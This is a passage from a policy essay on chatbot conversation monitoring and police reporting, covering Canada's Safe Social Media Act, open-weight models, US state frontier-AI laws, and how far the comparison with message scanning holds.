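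### What a lower threshold would cost

The false-alarm calculation from the EU debate shows why companies set a high bar for reporting users to the police. OpenAI publishes no figures, so the ones here are assumptions. Suppose 500 million people use a chatbot in a month and one in a million of them, or 500, is seriously planning violence. The software catches 90% of the planners, which is 450, and wrongly flags one in every 1,000 other users, which is about 500,000. Reviewers then pass on 80% of the real cases and 1% of the false ones. The police receive 360 correct reports and 5,000 mistaken ones, so about one report in 15 is correct.

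Suppose the company relaxes its criteria, so that reviewers pass on 95% of the real cases but also 5% of the false ones. The police learn of 68 more people who are planning violence and 20,000 more who are not. Overall, about one report in 60 is right. Under both policies, staff read the private conversations of half a million innocent people every month.

The real numbers could be much better. Planned violence is more common than one in a million if it includes threats against a partner, and reviewers who see months of conversation may rarely mistake a crime novelist for a killer. Sixty-eight potential attackers are also a lot to miss. But reviewers of abuse images can check the picture, whereas reviewers of threats must judge something that has not happened. If the police visit and nothing follows, nobody can tell whether the visit prevented an attack or the user never intended one, so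 companies will find it hard to learn from their mistakes.

### Canada's bill

The government's online-safety bill, the House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), came on 10 June. The bill, called the Safe Social Media Act, covers large chatbot services as well as social media. It would create a Digital Safety Commission, which would have to write guidelines on when a service should notify the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). The guidelines would cover content that gives reasonable grounds to suspect a risk that someone will kill or seriously injure another person. The risk need not be imminent, so the standard is lower than the one OpenAI applied in 2025, but the guidelines would only recommend reporting.

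Companies would also have to publish their criteria for contacting the police and how many times they did so. They would omit the circumstances of each report from the published version.

The bill does not require services to search proactively for harmful content, though later regulations could require them to use technology to block uploads of child abuse material. It also exempts private messaging on social media. The exemption does not mention chatbots, and its wording fits them badly because it protects messages sent to a limited number of other users, and a chatbot is not another user.

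Another clause requires a chatbot to interrupt the conversation when a user expresses suicidal thoughts or an intention to kill, and to direct the user to a crisis service staffed by people. A chatbot can't do this unless software assesses everything the user types, whatever the bill says about proactive searches. The loss of privacy can still be small if the software warns only the user, like the grooming detector that Levy and Robinson proposed for children's phones, because no reviewer or police officer needs to see the conversation.

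Canadian critics of the bill disagree about whether to amend it or reject it. Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, had opposed wider police reporting before the government introduced the bill. In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (2026), he argued that a rule for chatbots would presumably extend to emails, text messages and stored documents, which also pass through companies. He wanted companies to publish their standards and annual totals first, and the government to set uniform rules only if those standards proved too strict. The bill includes much of the transparency he asked for, but also the police guidelines he thought premature.

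The Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms (2026) wants Parliament to reject the bill, arguing that vague duties on chatbots would lead companies to censor too much. OpenMedia, a digital-rights group, prefers amendments. Its director told the heritage committee in November that companies should have to assess how each safety measure affects privacy and expression (Schuler, *OpenMedia to CHPC*). Even the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, which wants chatbots regulated, warned against relying only on making companies monitor and report private conversations, and would rather regulate how companies design their chatbots.

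In late September, after reports that ChatGPT had coached the Tumbler Ridge killer, Prime Minister Mark Carney promised that Parliament would address AI safety. *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* (Karadeglija, 2026) noted that it was unclear whether he meant this bill or another one. By 5 December the committee had one day of testimony left and expected to consider amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). The government has a majority, so it will decide which amendments pass.

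In the United States, the civil-liberties groups' work on private messages has focused mainly on what the police can demand. The ACLU and the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) campaigned for years to make officers get a warrant before reading stored emails, and the EFF has urged chatbot companies to insist on warrants too. A warrant requirement would not have stopped the report in Florida, because the company apparently went to the police itself. The groups' older argument about government agents could matter more if a state orders such reports, because defence lawyers could then challenge the evidence.

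### Open models

The weights of an AI model are the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who has them can run the model on their own computer without a company seeing the conversation. This protects someone planning an attack as much as a patient or a journalist with a secret. Users can also retrain an open model to remove its safeguards, and the developer can't recall a copy. Many AI safety advocates therefore want limits on releasing the weights of the most dangerous models.

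Biden's 2023 order asked the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, to study open-weight models. In March 2024 the CDT and Mozilla organised a letter defending openness. EPIC was more guarded and asked the agency to weigh the benefits and dangers across the whole range from open to closed models. In July 2024 the agency advised against restricting open weights for the time being and proposed monitoring the risks instead. SB 1047 did not ban open weights, but its critics expected it to discourage developers from releasing them by making developers liable for what others did with their models.

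The Trump administration has encouraged open models since 2025, and no federal law appears to forbid releasing model weights. The Senate draft of September 2026 would let the federal government block unsafe models, and it could presumably apply to open ones too.

The EFF can draw on the case of Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician it represented in the 1990s, who needed a government licence to publish encryption software. In 1999 a federal appeals panel treated his source code as speech, but the court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case. Model weights are harder to defend as speech, because programmers read source code to learn from it and hardly anyone can read billions of numbers. The privacy argument for open weights doesn't depend on whether weights are speech, and it gets stronger as hosted chatbots monitor their users more closely.

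### Duties on developers alone

Three state laws instead collect information about companies. California's SB 53 requires developers to publish safety frameworks, protects whistleblowers, and sets a 15-day deadline for reporting a critical safety incident, such as a model escaping its developer's control and injuring someone. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline and covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to *New York RAISE Act* by The Paypers (2026). In *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) describes Illinois's SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of these developers, starting in 2028.

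None of the three laws requires companies to identify their customers or send customers' conversations to the police. Oakland Privacy supported SB 53, but national groups were less involved. The EFF and EPIC defended states' power to pass AI laws in 2025, which is not the same as supporting these laws. No large civil-liberties group seems to have campaigned against them.

The laws could still increase monitoring indirectly. A developer that fears its model could help someone make a biological weapon will probably search conversations for signs of this and describe the search in its safety framework. SB 53 then requires the company to follow its published framework, so it can't easily stop a search it began voluntarily. Privacy groups raised a similar objection to the Council's text on message scanning, which would require risky services to reduce their risks. Legislators could limit the effect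 by asking developers to publish how many conversations their staff read and how long the company keeps them.

### How far the comparison with message scanning goes

Of the AI safety proposals, conversation review most resembles message scanning. Software searches everyone's private text without requiring suspicion, classifiers make most of the decisions, and the company can add new subjects without telling users. The reviews already cover more than violence. Europol's interest in using message scanning for "other crime areas" suggests that police would find uses for chatbot logs too.

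Encryption is the central issue in the fights over messages, but it is hardly an issue with chatbots, because the company is one end of the conversation. That could change. In the winter of 2025 to 2026, Signal's founder, Moxie Marlinspike, introduced Confer, a chatbot designed so that its operator can't read what users type. A government that wanted such a service to report users to the police would face much the same choice as British ministers did over WhatsApp.

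The comparison with message scanning mostly fails for rules on computing power and developer duties. At most a few dozen companies train the largest models, and they have lawyers and don't expect anonymity, while the EU's scanning plan could have exposed hundreds of millions of people to a search. The rules would become comparable only if a government lowered its thresholds far enough to reach ordinary customers. The Commerce Department's rule would have reached them from the start.

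The two causes also differ in their evidence. Nobody doubts that child abuse images exist, and survivors can describe the harm to legislators. Experts disagree about how likely an AI catastrophe is, and there are no survivors to testify. This makes a general search harder to justify on grounds of catastrophic risk, because courts weigh an intrusion against a demonstrated need. Tumbler Ridge did have victims, and ministers acted within weeks, but they demanded that OpenAI report more users. No comparable group of families is asking for published frameworks and audits, the measures that intrude least on privacy.
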